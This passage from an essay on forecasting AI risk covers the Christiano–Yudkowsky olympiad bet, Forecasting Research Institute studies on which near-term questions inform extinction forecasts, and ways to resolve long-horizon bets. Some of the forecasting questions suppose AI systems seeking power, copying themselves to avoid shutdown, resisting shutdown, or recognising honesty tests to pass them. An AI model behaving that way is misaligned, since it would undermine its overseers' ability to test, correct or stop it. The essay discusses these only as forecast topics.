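People with very different views about takeoff could also have taken the winning side of the bet. One commenter in 2022 said that he would take Yudkowsky's side, but probably for other reasons, and that most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%. Another put the chance at 30% on little more than intuition. By Christiano's arithmetic, this second commenter earned almost 2 bits against him, nearly twice what Yudkowsky did. Someone who expected current methods to improve quickly could win the bet while still expecting a smooth takeoff.

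Critics of the betting norm can fairly say that the search for a bet on takeoff ended with a proxy. The two men had identified a more informative question about the order of events, but bet on one that would resolve by 2025. By the time the bet resolved, at least one reader of the bet post had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

But the search for a bet didn't replace the discussion of takeoff. Most of the 2021 exchange was about the history of technology, the evolution of human intelligence and whether AI progress follows trends. Christiano wasn't sure that betting was a good use of their time, and favoured it partly because arguing had been so slow. Before the result was known, he also published a list of what it would not settle, which Simon and Ehrlich never did. Christiano lost the bet, but anyone who cites the medal as proof of a hard takeoff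 has to answer his statement, written more than three years earlier, that it would be little evidence about continuous progress.

In his post, Christiano says how much he would change his own probability of a hard takeoff, but he gives no corresponding figure for Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thought a gold unlikely, so its absence could not have changed his mind much, and the bet was never a serious test of his view. Under Christiano's 2022 terms, his probability should rise by less than the full move from 30% to 50%, because the medal came in only one year and the models missed the hardest problem. Neither man seems to have announced a new figure in the discussion of the bet.

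## How much near-term questions reveal about long-run risk

Paul Christiano made a quick personal estimate of how much a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff. The Forecasting Research Institute has collected similar estimates from several dozen people about whether AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe by 2100. Its researchers asked each person for a probability, then asked what it would be if a particular nearer-term event happened. From the answers they calculated how informative each nearer-term question was about the long-run risk, which makes it possible to measure how weak the popular proxies are.

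### Value of information

A near-term question tells a forecaster a lot if they are unsure of the answer and learning it could substantially change their long-run forecast. Value of information accounts for both conditions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the improvement a forecaster expects in their score on the long-run question from learning the near-term answer. The score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits, the unit Christiano used for credit.

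Suppose a forecaster's probability of catastrophe is *p* now and would be *q* after learning an answer. If *q* is the better-informed number, the expected gain from moving to it is:

*q* × log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) × log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The value of information is the average of the gain after a yes and the gain after a no, weighted by the forecaster's probability for each answer.

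A forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% might consider both whether a serious AI warning event will happen and whether a model will reach a certain benchmark score.

| | Warning event | Benchmark result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 20% | 50% |
| Chance of catastrophe after a yes | 30% | 11% |
| Chance of catastrophe after a no | 5% | 9% |
| Value of information | 0.064 bits | 0.0008 bits |
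| Percentage of the maximum | 13.6% | 0.17% |

Both sets of numbers are consistent, because the chances after a yes and after a no average to 10% when weighted by the probability of each answer. For the warning event, moving from 10% to 30% gains 0.222 bits and moving from 10% to 5% gains 0.024 bits, so the expected gain is 0.2 × 0.222 + 0.8 × 0.024, or 0.064 bits. The benchmark result gains about 0.0008 bits either way. The benchmark question is harder to predict and would make a good bet, but the warning event is about 80 times as informative.

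The last row of the table gives each value as a percentage of the maximum, which is the value of a question that revealed whether the catastrophe will happen. For a forecaster at 10%, that maximum is 0.469 bits. McCaslin and colleagues use this percentage because a forecaster who is nearly certain has little left to learn. Any question would have a tiny value in bits for someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million, and the percentage allows a fair comparison with someone at 20%.

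A question's value depends partly on who is forecasting. The honesty test from the earlier example is worth 21% of the maximum to the optimist and nothing to the pessimist, whose view it can't change. By the same formula, the olympiad question was worth about 1.3% of the maximum to Christiano as evidence about a hard takeoff.

### Questions that experts proposed

McCaslin and colleagues wanted to know whether people could find more informative questions by deliberately looking for them. They interviewed 21 experts, most of them with a background in AI risk, and 3 superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, by 2100. They then proposed events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability a lot, usually one event for each of three dates. The researchers offered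 $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the best questions.

A separate team then wrote the resolution criteria, so the experts could spend the hour on what would change their minds and leave most of the wording to others. The interviews yielded 75 questions, which the researchers describe as all objectively resolvable, although their appendix marks a few as unfinished, some because they were too similar to another question. They also report that some interviewees, mostly older professors, wouldn't follow the format, which made it much harder and sometimes impossible to turn their ideas into questions. Still, every question that forecasters went on to rate at length had written resolution criteria.

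Eight superforecasters, who on average put the chance of extinction at 0.25%, spent about a minute on each question and then about 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list. Eleven experts who were more worried about AI, and whose average was 16.8%, each rated a few questions from the list. The superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. The table gives each group's average score for some of the questions, as a percentage of the maximum.

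| Question | Origin | Deadline | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response doesn't reduce the risk | Interviews | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of voting, their money or other basics | Interviews | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years | Interviews | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
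| Developers shut down a costly AI that sought power | Interviews | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think cheap extinction-level pathogens are feasible | Interviews | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI spending is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention | Interviews | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists | Interviews | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved alignment for superintelligence | Platform | 2027 | 0.28% | Not asked |
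| A computer passes the Kapor–Kurzweil Turing test | Platform | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| AI matches graduate students on a broad exam | Platform | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| A language model beats a top chess grandmaster | Platform | 2029 | 0.00% | Not asked |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular platform questions (*p* = .025, meaning that a gap this large would be unlikely if there were no real difference). Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions with later deadlines, the interview questions were eleven times as informative, but there were so few questions and forecasters that this gap could easily have been due to chance (*p* = .10).

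This supports the critics' complaint about popular questions but undermines their explanation of it. The interview questions also had written terms, so if written terms made questions uninformative, the interview questions should have done as badly as the others. Popularity seems the more likely cause. McCaslin and colleagues point out that the popular questions are often interesting in themselves and that nobody on the platforms was trying to make them informative about extinction.

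The comparison favours the interview questions in one respect. The researchers used quick ratings to choose most of the interview questions on the shorter list, but chose the platform questions mainly by how many people had forecast on them. They also added two interview questions picked at random from the lower half of the quick ratings, which scored 0.02% and 0.26%, about the same as the platform questions. Some of the interview questions' advantage may therefore come from having 75 questions to choose from.

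### How close the best questions are to the catastrophe

The top two scores in the superforecasters' column each depend heavily on one person. On the question about AI shutting people out of basic parts of life, one forecaster scored 25% of the maximum, while the other seven must have averaged about 0.5%. The high scorer gave the event only a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. This scenario therefore accounted for half of that person's total probability of extinction (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%).

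A question can therefore score well because the event it describes is an early part of the catastrophe. The top question is the clearest example. By the time AI has killed over a million people and a panel has concluded that the world's response isn't working, few people will need a forecasting question to know that AI is dangerous. Such a question scores as informative but is of little use to someone who has to decide in the next few years how cautious to be. It would also make a poor bet, since the superforecasters gave the event a 6% chance of happening by 2050.

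The revenue question, by contrast, resolves by 2030 and is about ordinary commercial figures. The superforecasters gave it a 33% chance of resolving yes, and a yes would make them, on average, 2.5 times as worried about extinction. It ranked third, which shows that an economic question with a clear answer can score higher than many questions that sound more directly related to extinction. Defenders of betting can fairly cite it, since it resembles questions people already bet on.

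But the revenue question's third place is uncertain. When the same superforecasters spent a minute on it in the first round, all who answered gave it a value of zero. The main survey found no statistically significant difference between the average scores of any two questions, and McCaslin and colleagues caution against putting much weight on the ratings of individual questions. The comparison between the two sets of questions is stronger evidence than the ranking within either set.

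### What the platforms ask about

McCaslin and colleagues also sorted their questions and 265 AI questions from forecasting sites by topic. Almost all of the 265 came from Metaculus and Manifold. A question could have several topics, so the shares are of topic labels:

- *Alignment* made up 20% of the labels for the interview questions and 12% for the platform questions.
- *Harms from AI* made up 20% and 7%.
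- *Acceleration*, meaning AI capabilities and investment, made up 36% and 48%.
- *Social, political and economic matters* made up 24% and 33%.

As critics of the betting norm would predict, alignment and harm make up a larger share of the questions that concerned experts say would change their minds than of the questions on forecasting sites. But acceleration was the largest category in both sets, so even experts who were looking for cruxes often chose capabilities. The platforms also had more alignment questions in total, 47 against 25, so someone who wants to forecast on alignment can find questions there, though they are a small part of what the platforms offer.

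These shares can't show that betting caused the difference. Questions on Metaculus also lean toward capabilities, and nobody there has to agree on a bet. This lean could come from the need for clear answers, from what users enjoy, or from who the users are. The experts were also a particular group. The researchers found them through their funders and contacts, and 13 of the 21 put the chance of extinction above 10%.

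In one small check, writing resolution criteria did not seem to turn unusual ideas into standard questions. A member of the research team rated how different the interview questions on alignment were from the closest platform questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The experts' original ideas averaged 0.67 and the finished questions averaged 0.71. Some questions became more distinctive once they had resolution criteria, and others became less so. This is thin evidence because it rests on one person's judgement of about 30 questions.

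### Early questions and late ones

The questions that the concerned experts rated averaged 0.63% of the maximum if they resolve by 2030 and 5.9% if they resolve from 2040 to 2070. This difference was statistically significant (*p* = .043) and remained when the researchers left out any one question or any one expert. The superforecasters saw little difference, with averages of 1.2% and 1.5% for the interview questions.

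The experts' top two questions were both about the state of alignment in 2070. A bettor who insisted on a result within a few years couldn't use either one. This gives some support to the critics' worry about short deadlines, at least for people who are already concerned about AI. They expect the informative evidence to come late, but waiting for it is risky because several of them expect the danger to come before 2070.

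The experts' ratings don't show that capability questions are useless. A Metaculus question about AI matching graduate students by 2040 scored 4.19% with the experts, higher than most of the interview questions they rated, but 0.14% with the superforecasters. The two groups also disagreed about alignment questions, which the superforecasters mostly rated low. Averaging the two groups' scores would hide the fact that a question can be a weak proxy for one group and a fairly strong one for the other.

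### Whether an answer brings two people closer

A question can be valuable to each of two people without reducing their disagreement, so the institute's researchers also measure the value of discrimination, which is how much they expect an answer to bring two people's views closer together.

The measure starts with the current disagreement. If the pessimist is right, the optimist would gain by adopting the pessimist's probability, and vice versa. Since nobody knows who is right, the measure counts both gains. It then repeats the calculation with the probabilities the two people would hold after a yes and after a no. The expected future disagreement is the average of those two results, weighted by a compromise between their forecasts of a yes. Subtracting it from the current disagreement gives the value of discrimination, which is positive if the two expect to move closer and negative if they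 expect to move further apart.

The two versions of the honesty test have opposite effects on expected disagreement. The optimist and the pessimist start 2.4 bits apart. The first version, which can change only the optimist's view, raises their expected disagreement to about 2.95 bits, an increase of 23%. The second, which models can rarely distinguish from ordinary use, lowers it to about 1.72 bits, a decrease of about 28%.

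The first test shows that more evidence does not always settle an argument. The optimist and the pessimist both expect the model to pass, and when it does they will disagree more than before, even though both reasoned correctly from their own assumptions.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The institute tested how far real opponents could get in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the eight-week project, which ran in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, and the median concerned participant put it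 at 25%.

The participants wrote out their reasoning on a private forum and met in pairs for video calls, in which each had to summarise the other's view and then look for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They and the researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions that the participants answered in about ten minutes each, and developed four more for about an hour's work each. Almost all the questions resolve by 2030.

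One of the best of these cruxes was whether an organisation that tests AI models would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best ones can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, ranked by how much of their disagreement the question would close, the gap between their forecasts was expected to shrink by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

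The group medians show why the effect is so small. The median concerned participant put the chance of a yes at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 1%. After a yes, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%. That tenfold increase might change how seriously sceptics take the danger, but the concerned median would still be 25%. After a no, the concerned median would be about 23% and the sceptics' would be 0.1%. Whatever the evaluators find, the two medians will be more than 22 points apart.

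Progress in AI's abilities was a weak crux. A question about AI's coding ability was worth 0.48% of the maximum to the median concerned participant and nothing to the median sceptic. A question about AI solving new mathematical problems was worth 0.29% and nothing, respectively. The two groups also made similar forecasts for coding, with medians of 65% and 70% for a yes. For mathematics, the sceptics thought a yes more likely, at 20% against 10%. The median participants in both groups gave no value to six questions, including whether AI could write published review articles and hit apps by itself, and whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030.

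More than half of each group thought that the growth question had little to do with AI risk. Some pointed out that 4% growth isn't unusual, since the US grew that fast in the late 1990s. One participant thought that large economic gains from AI might be a good sign, because companies would need fairly well-aligned AI to make money from it. The gains might also be a bad sign, because AI would be more capable. If these considerations cancel out, a forecaster can think that growth matters a lot and still learn nothing about AI risk from the growth figure.

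The question that scored highest with the concerned group asked whether growth would exceed 15% in a year before 2070. It scored 8.9% of the maximum for the median concerned participant. MacAskill's bet with Moll is about growth on a similar scale by 2033, so an economic bet can be about something one side sees as a crux if the threshold is high enough. But the question scored only 0.02% of the maximum for the median sceptic, so a result that mattered to MacAskill's side could leave many sceptics' views on extinction unchanged.

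Among questions that resolve by 2030, each group would learn most from whether people they already trusted had changed their minds. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster would put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their probability of catastrophe had halved. The median sceptic would learn nothing from the alignment researchers' change of mind. This limits Muehlhauser's proposal to bet on where expert opinion is heading, because the two sides would first have to agree on whose opinion counts.

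### Why one question rarely decides

The researchers had hoped for better cruxes, and the Forecasting Research Institute invited readers to propose some. It also said that if a decisive crux existed, the two groups would already disagree less, which is a reason to expect that nobody would find one.

The argument relies on the same averaging rule that determined Christiano's probability of a hard takeoff if no AI won gold. By that rule, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't think there is more than a 10% chance that their estimate will ever reach 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The sceptic therefore has to expect that most of what they learn will leave their estimate roughly unchanged.

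Rosenberg and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a decisive question. Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1%, and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think that extinction is 90% likely if AI causes an economic transformation by 2030 and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. Learning whether the transformation happened would remove over 99% of their disagreement. But this works only because they agree on how dangerous the transformation would be and disagree about whether it will happen by 2030, which Alice thinks is 1% likely and Bob thinks is 44% likely.

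Unlike Alice and Bob, the real participants often expected similar things in the near term and drew different conclusions from them. Asked when AI will have displaced humans as the main force determining the future, the concerned group gave a median year of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. A question that resolves in 2030 can do little to distinguish between two accounts that agree until then and diverge over the following centuries.

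This result helps both defenders and critics of the betting norm. The project's 22 participants weren't looking for bets, and they had eight weeks, moderators and a formula for what they wanted, yet they found only small cruxes. The shortage of decisive near-term questions therefore doesn't have to mean that the betting norm steers people toward poor ones. But anyone who presents a bet on next year's AI capabilities as a test of who is right about extinction now has to explain why it would be a better test than the questions they found.

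Several small cruxes might add up. If each question closed 5% of the remaining disagreement, 14 of them would halve it. But this would require the questions to be independent, and the institute assumes that they aren't. If evaluators find dangerous abilities, for example, it is also more likely that AI writes and deploys other AI systems. The project didn't ask participants what they would think if several of the events happened together.

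McCaslin and colleagues asked only seven superforecasters how the answers to shorter-term questions would change their estimates of extinction risk. They combined four of the most informative interview questions into 16 scenarios, from none of the events happening to all of them. If all four happened, the superforecasters' average probability of extinction would rise to 10.7 times its current level. If none happened, it would fall to 0.3 times its current level, but two of the four questions don't resolve until 2050.

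### Forecasting one's own change of mind

All these numbers depend on people predicting how they would react to something that hasn't happened. Most forecasting research tests predictions about the world, and McCaslin and colleagues say nobody knows how accurate people are at conditional forecasts of this kind. Their forecasters often gave inconsistent answers at first, such as a higher probability for extinction and a warning event both happening than for extinction happening at all. The survey software flagged these answers and prompted people to revise them.

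A better check on reliability is whether someone gives a similar answer twice. The superforecasters rated most of the questions in both the one-minute and the 20-minute rounds, which were about two months apart. For the questions that resolve by 2030, a person's first value barely predicted their second (the correlation was 0.03). For the later questions, the correlation was 0.99. This is weaker evidence of consistency than it looks, because a few extreme values can produce a high correlation by themselves, and one forecaster's extreme rating dominated the top question's score in both rounds. Some of the change in the 2030 ratings may reflect more careful thought, and the wording of a few questions also changed.

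The nine-fold advantage of the interview questions comes from this same set of early questions. The interview questions are still more likely than not to be better than the popular ones, since several of the popular ones, such as those on chess and films, have little connection to extinction on any theory. But the multiple could easily be five or fifteen with another eight forecasters.

People may also imagine different events when they think about a question resolving yes, even if they are reading the same resolution criteria. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a question on whether an AI will resist being shut down. A concerned participant might imagine an AI that resists a powerful government, while a sceptic might imagine a harmless incident that technically meets the criteria. Each would honestly estimate how they would react to a yes, but they would be estimating their reactions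 to different events.

It can be unclear even whether an event should raise or lower someone's estimate of long-run risk. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group gave forecasts twice on "escalating warning shots", in which AI causes two disasters, the second worse than the first. Such disasters would have raised the median participant's probability of catastrophe to 37% in the ten-minute version, but lowered it to 17% in the hour-long version. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the interview study explained that a disaster suggests AI is more dangerous than people thought, but could also frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that the concerned group expected lower risk after escalating disasters mostly because governments might act.

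Forecasters have changed their minds by more than some of these ratings would suggest. Between the main survey in July 2023 and the survey of scenarios in early 2024, two superforecasters roughly quadrupled their probabilities of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers thought that events in between or working through the scenarios might explain the increases. Among the concerned participants, the median forecast fell from 25% to 20% during the eight weeks of the collaboration. Three of the six who lowered their forecasts gave the growing attention to AI policy as the reason. In both cases, people seem to have changed their forecasts because of a general impression of how things were going, which no single question captured.

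In Barnett's case, by contrast, early progress on his milestones moved his date for AGI by only a few years. The only way to find out which pattern is typical is to ask the same people again after the questions resolve, which McCaslin and colleagues suggest doing from 2030.

The samples were also small. Four to six experts rated each interview question, and eight superforecasters rated most of them. In both studies, nearly all of the sceptics were superforecasters and all of the concerned participants were experts, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a difference came from people's views on risk or from their training. The large gap between the groups in the adversarial collaboration isn't in doubt, because the researchers chose people who disagreed. The 5% figure is less certain because it comes from a single group of 22 people and the questions they happened to think of.

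### Whether good short-run forecasters know more about the long run

Near-term questions could also show who forecasts well, even if their answers reveal little about extinction, and someone with a good record on AI might deserve more trust about 2100. This is the reasoning behind giving Yudkowsky credit for his 16% forecast on the olympiad.

In the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, experts and superforecasters forecast both near-term events and long-run dangers, including nuclear weapons, biological risks and AI. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. The two groups spent months sharing arguments, with rewards for persuasive ones, but neither persuaded the other much. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the two groups often agreed about short-term developments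 in AI while disagreeing about extinction.

The olympiad was one exception. The superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI reached the gold standard in July 2025, so both groups' forecasts were too late, and the superforecasters, who were less worried, were further off. Taken alone, this looks like a reason to trust the experts more about AI.

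By 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved, and the institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on them and how much long-run risk they had forecast. Anyone who cites the olympiad forecasts in favour of the group more worried about long-run risk is therefore picking out one question, when the resolved questions as a whole favour neither group.

The lack of a correlation doesn't show that short-run accuracy is irrelevant to long-run judgement. If most participants forecast the resolved questions about equally well, a correlation would be hard to detect. The questions also covered several subjects, and someone could be good at forecasting AI and poor at forecasting the rest. Most evidence that some people forecast better than others comes from questions that resolve within two years. In one well-known competition, the average question was open for 214 days. Philip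 Tetlock and colleagues found that experts could beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on some kinds of question, though their forecasts were much less accurate than those for two years or less. Nobody has comparable evidence for forecasts that run to 2100.

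## Ways to make the hard questions resolvable

The question rated most informative about extinction by concerned experts asks whether an aligned AGI will exist by 2070. The researchers who ran the interviews wrote terms for resolving it, although it sounds too vague to bet on. This suggests that people settle for proxies partly because better questions take more work to write. McCaslin and colleagues name labour as the main drawback of their method. They think later projects could reduce it with shorter interviews, one or two questions per expert and help from language models. With other methods, bettors may have to trust a judge, leave money tied up for decades, or rely on strangers to forecast honestly.

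### Clusters of small questions

A cluster breaks a large question into many small ones. Both sides agree on the list, each gives a probability for every item, and an observer compares their forecasts as the answers come in. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) want each item to correlate strongly with the long-run outcome but only weakly with the other items. Their example is a scenario in which AI displaces many white-collar workers by about 2040. In 2015, experts who had been told to balance those two properties nominated three early signs of it.

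Suppose a pessimist gives each of ten warning signs a 60% chance and an optimist gives each 40%. Each sign that appears multiplies the odds in the pessimist's favour by 1.5, and each one that doesn't divides them by 1.5. If eight appear, the result favours the pessimist by 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1. If the ten signs are really five pairs that always appear together, the same result favours the pessimist by only 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1.

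If five of the ten signs appear, the odds don't change. Tetlock considers such split decisions useful because they suggest that the truth lies between the two positions. He also thinks opponents need a neutral party, such as a think tank, to help design the wager. Simon and Ehrlich never agreed on a second bet, partly because they disliked each other.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has an objective way to check how well people choose the items. A cluster also can't correct an error that all its items share. For example, ten public tests of honesty are no better than one if a misaligned model can recognise all ten.

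### Conditional bets

A conditional bet counts only if some earlier event happens; otherwise, everyone gets their stake back. Bettors usually set up a pair, one on the outcome if the event happens and one on the same outcome if it doesn't. The gap between the two prices shows how much their forecast of the outcome depends on the event.

This helps when two people agree about an event but disagree about what it means. The optimist and the pessimist in the honesty test example couldn't bet on the test itself. But they could agree now to bet on alignment at even odds if the model passes, since a pass would leave the optimist 90% confident that it was aligned and the pessimist 20% confident. To settle the bet, somebody would still have to find out whether the model was aligned.

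Conditional bets on extinction already exist. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* lets people bet on whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, given different answers to four questions from the interview study. In May 2026, the price was 45% if developers shut down a power-seeking AI before 2050 and 13% if they don't. It was 13% if revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 and 5% if it doesn't.

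These prices are almost impossible to reconcile. The overall chance of extinction must lie between the two prices in each pair, so the revenue pair implies at most 13% and the shutdown pair implies at least 13%. Both pairs can be right only if revenue is certain to double and developers are certain never to shut down such an AI. Only two people had traded, and anyone who corrected the prices might have to wait until 2100 for the reward.

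Karger and colleagues extend the idea to conditional trees, in which each event leads to further questions about later ones. To choose the events, they propose an "Evidence Ratio". This is the difference between forecasters' average estimates if the event happens and if it doesn't, divided by how much forecasters differ from one another within each branch. If the averages are 20% and 8%, and the typical spread within each branch is 4 points, the ratio is 3. A question about whether the Red Sox will win the World Series would score about zero, because the answer would barely change the estimates.

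The ratio is higher for events whose meaning forecasters agree on, which makes sense for warning policymakers. The honesty test would score low because the optimist and the pessimist differ so widely about what a pass would show. Anyone who uses the ratio to look for cruxes could therefore discard the events that most clearly show where two sides disagree.

### Judges for loosely worded questions

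Instead of defining every term, bettors can name someone to interpret the terms later. They agree on the wording, the judge, a replacement, a voting rule if there are several judges, and a date. On that date the judge looks at whatever evidence exists and rules. McCaslin and colleagues used this method for several questions:

- *Advanced AI.* By 2030, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he is at least 90% confident that an AI fits his own definition of an advanced system that plans and understands its strategic situation. If he is unavailable, a panel decides.
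- *Understanding how models work.* The researcher Chris Olah, or a panel he nominates, judges that progress in interpreting language models has been at or above the 80th percentile of expectations. This is one of two ways for the question to resolve yes.
- *Alignment difficulty.* In 2070, the leaders of top alignment organisations put the median risk of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2100 above 10%. A proof that alignment is computationally intractable would also count.

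The alignment question closely matches the claim that "alignment is hard", but its answer may depend on who the judges are. People who lead alignment organisations often chose that work because they thought the danger was serious. A sceptic could expect them to report more than 10% however well alignment was going, and so would have little reason to bet on no. The Carlsmith question avoids this problem because nobody is better placed than Carlsmith to say whether a system fits his definition. But bettors still have to forecast how he will apply it, as well as how the technology will develop.

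On Manifold, the person who writes a question usually judges it. The question *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?* asks whether one event will make several major AI organisations sharply increase their focus on alignment. At least two must come from a list of OpenAI, DeepMind, Google, Meta AI Research, Microsoft and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Google owns DeepMind, so a literal reader could count one company's change twice. A change at Anthropic would not count toward the two. The question's writer promises to settle ambiguities "in the spirit of the question", which would prevent the double counting, but it is less clear how that would apply to Anthropic.

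A judge with that freedom can prevent some unfair results. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, people predict an event correctly but lose on the small print so often that traders have a rude name for them. But the freedom also makes the ruling harder to predict, and a trader may do better by studying the judge's past decisions than by studying AI.

Some question writers plan to use AI systems as judges. Manifold's *Will AGI create a consensus among experts* will resolve a year after AGI arrives, based mainly on three leading AIs' assessments of whether at least 90% of leading developers have agreed on a clear plan for developing AI safely. AI judges are cheap, and at least some will probably be available whenever AGI arrives. But a pessimist who expects advanced AIs to deceive people has no reason to accept their ruling on a question about AI safety.

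### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring works without an outcome or a judge. The organisers recruit forecasters with good records and randomly divide them into two teams that cannot communicate. Everyone answers the same question, and each person's prize depends on how close their answer is to the other team's median. Karger and colleagues reduce the prize as the squared distance from that median grows. The forecasters can learn their scores within days, even if the question is about 2100.

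Suppose the question is the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the prize is $100 minus $1 times the square of the answer's distance, in percentage points, from the other team's median forecast. The other team's five forecasts are 2%, 4%, 8%, 12% and 30%, so their median is 8%. An answer of 7% is one point away and earns $99. An answer of 12% is four points away and earns $84, and an answer of 15% earns $51. An answer of 18% or more earns nothing. Changing the highest forecast from 30% to 90% would not affect these prizes, because the median would still be 8%.

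The rule is meant to reward honest work. A forecaster who studies the evidence and arrives at 10% should expect other careful people with the same evidence to arrive at about 10% too. Her own estimate is then her best guess about their median, so she reports it.

The incentive fails if everyone expects the others to be lazy. Karger and colleagues imagine three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, forecasting pandemic deaths over the next century. They can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if they all match. If all three answer zero, or all three answer 100 million, none of them gains by doing more work. These lazy answers stop being stable only if Bob and Charlie know that Anna will always do the serious work, and that doing it themselves would lead them to the same answer.

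To make that assumption realistic, the organisers can recruit superforecasters, who have reputations to protect, keep team membership anonymous to prevent collusion, and require everyone to contribute visibly to their team's debate. Large teams also reduce the temptation to ignore evidence that others may not have seen. If each person has a 10% chance of finding an obscure but important article, the chance that all 50 members of the other team miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The person who found it can therefore expect the other team to take it into account.

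The assumption that careful people reach the same answer is harder to defend for AI risk, because careful people have studied the subject for months and still disagree enormously. In the formal model behind reciprocal scoring, a forecaster wants both to be right and to win the prize, so her best answer is a weighted average of her own estimate and the average she expects from everyone else. She therefore reports her own view only when she expects that average to match it.

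Now suppose her own estimate is 30% but she expects the others to average 8%. If the prize matters three times as much to her as accuracy, her best answer is 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 8%, or 13.5%. If it matters nine times as much, her best answer falls to 10.2%. Karger and colleagues recommend large prizes because they encourage effort. On a subject where forecasters know they disagree, large prizes would also encourage them to hide the disagreement.

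Karger and colleagues report that, in earlier experiments on events whose outcomes the researchers could check, people who predicted one another's forecasts were often as accurate as people who predicted the events themselves. For longer horizons, they offer only a projection that these reciprocal forecasts will lose accuracy more slowly than ordinary ones. They also concede that two teams may agree because they share a misconception.

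To narrow this gap, Karger and colleagues want to pair every slow question with a reciprocal version, a practice they call shadowing. Forecasters would predict both the event and the other team's median forecast. As the slow questions resolved, researchers could check how well the reciprocal scores had predicted accuracy on the events themselves. This would show whether to trust reciprocal scores over five or ten years, but trusting them for 2100 would still require extrapolation.

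### Markets that settle on their own price

A market can also use its closing price as the result. Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen proposed such a design in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023). Traders forecast in turn, and each can see all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing. It then pays most traders according to how well their forecasts match the final one, and pays the last few a flat fee.

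Suppose a market pays traders for improving the forecast, as measured by the logarithmic score. If a trader moves the forecast from 10% to 20% and the final forecast is 30%, she earns 0.3 × log₂(0.20/0.10) + 0.7 × log₂(0.80/0.90), or about 0.18 bits. If the final forecast is 10% instead, she loses about 0.05 bits. A trader with good evidence should be willing to move the forecast, because she expects later traders to consider her forecast and add their own evidence.

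The final forecast is a reasonable substitute for the truth only if later traders know more than earlier ones. In the takeoff dispute, both sides have mostly read the same economic history and draw different conclusions from it. A late trader may hold a different opinion without knowing more, and whoever guessed which camp would trade last would profit. If traders all expect the price to stay near 10%, nothing outside the market would ever prove them wrong. John Maynard Keynes described a similar problem in a newspaper beauty contest, where readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will choose. Karger and colleagues trace their method to the same thought experiment.

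*A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (Prelec, 2004) proposes another approach, in which respondents give their own answer and predict how common each answer will be. The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. If 30% of researchers say that current alignment methods will fail, but respondents expected only 15% to say so, that answer earns a bonus. This gives researchers a reason to admit a view they think is unpopular, which could be valuable in a field where people worry about their reputations. But the method measures what researchers believe, and they could all be wrong.

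### Paying before the catastrophe

People betting on extinction can copy Caplan's 2017 bet with Yudkowsky, in which the sceptic pays first. Such a bet needs no judge, because the sceptic wins if anyone is alive when the bet ends.

The terms imply a break-even chance of catastrophe, which depends on what the money would otherwise have earned:

break-even chance = 1 − advance × (1 + interest rate)^years / repayment

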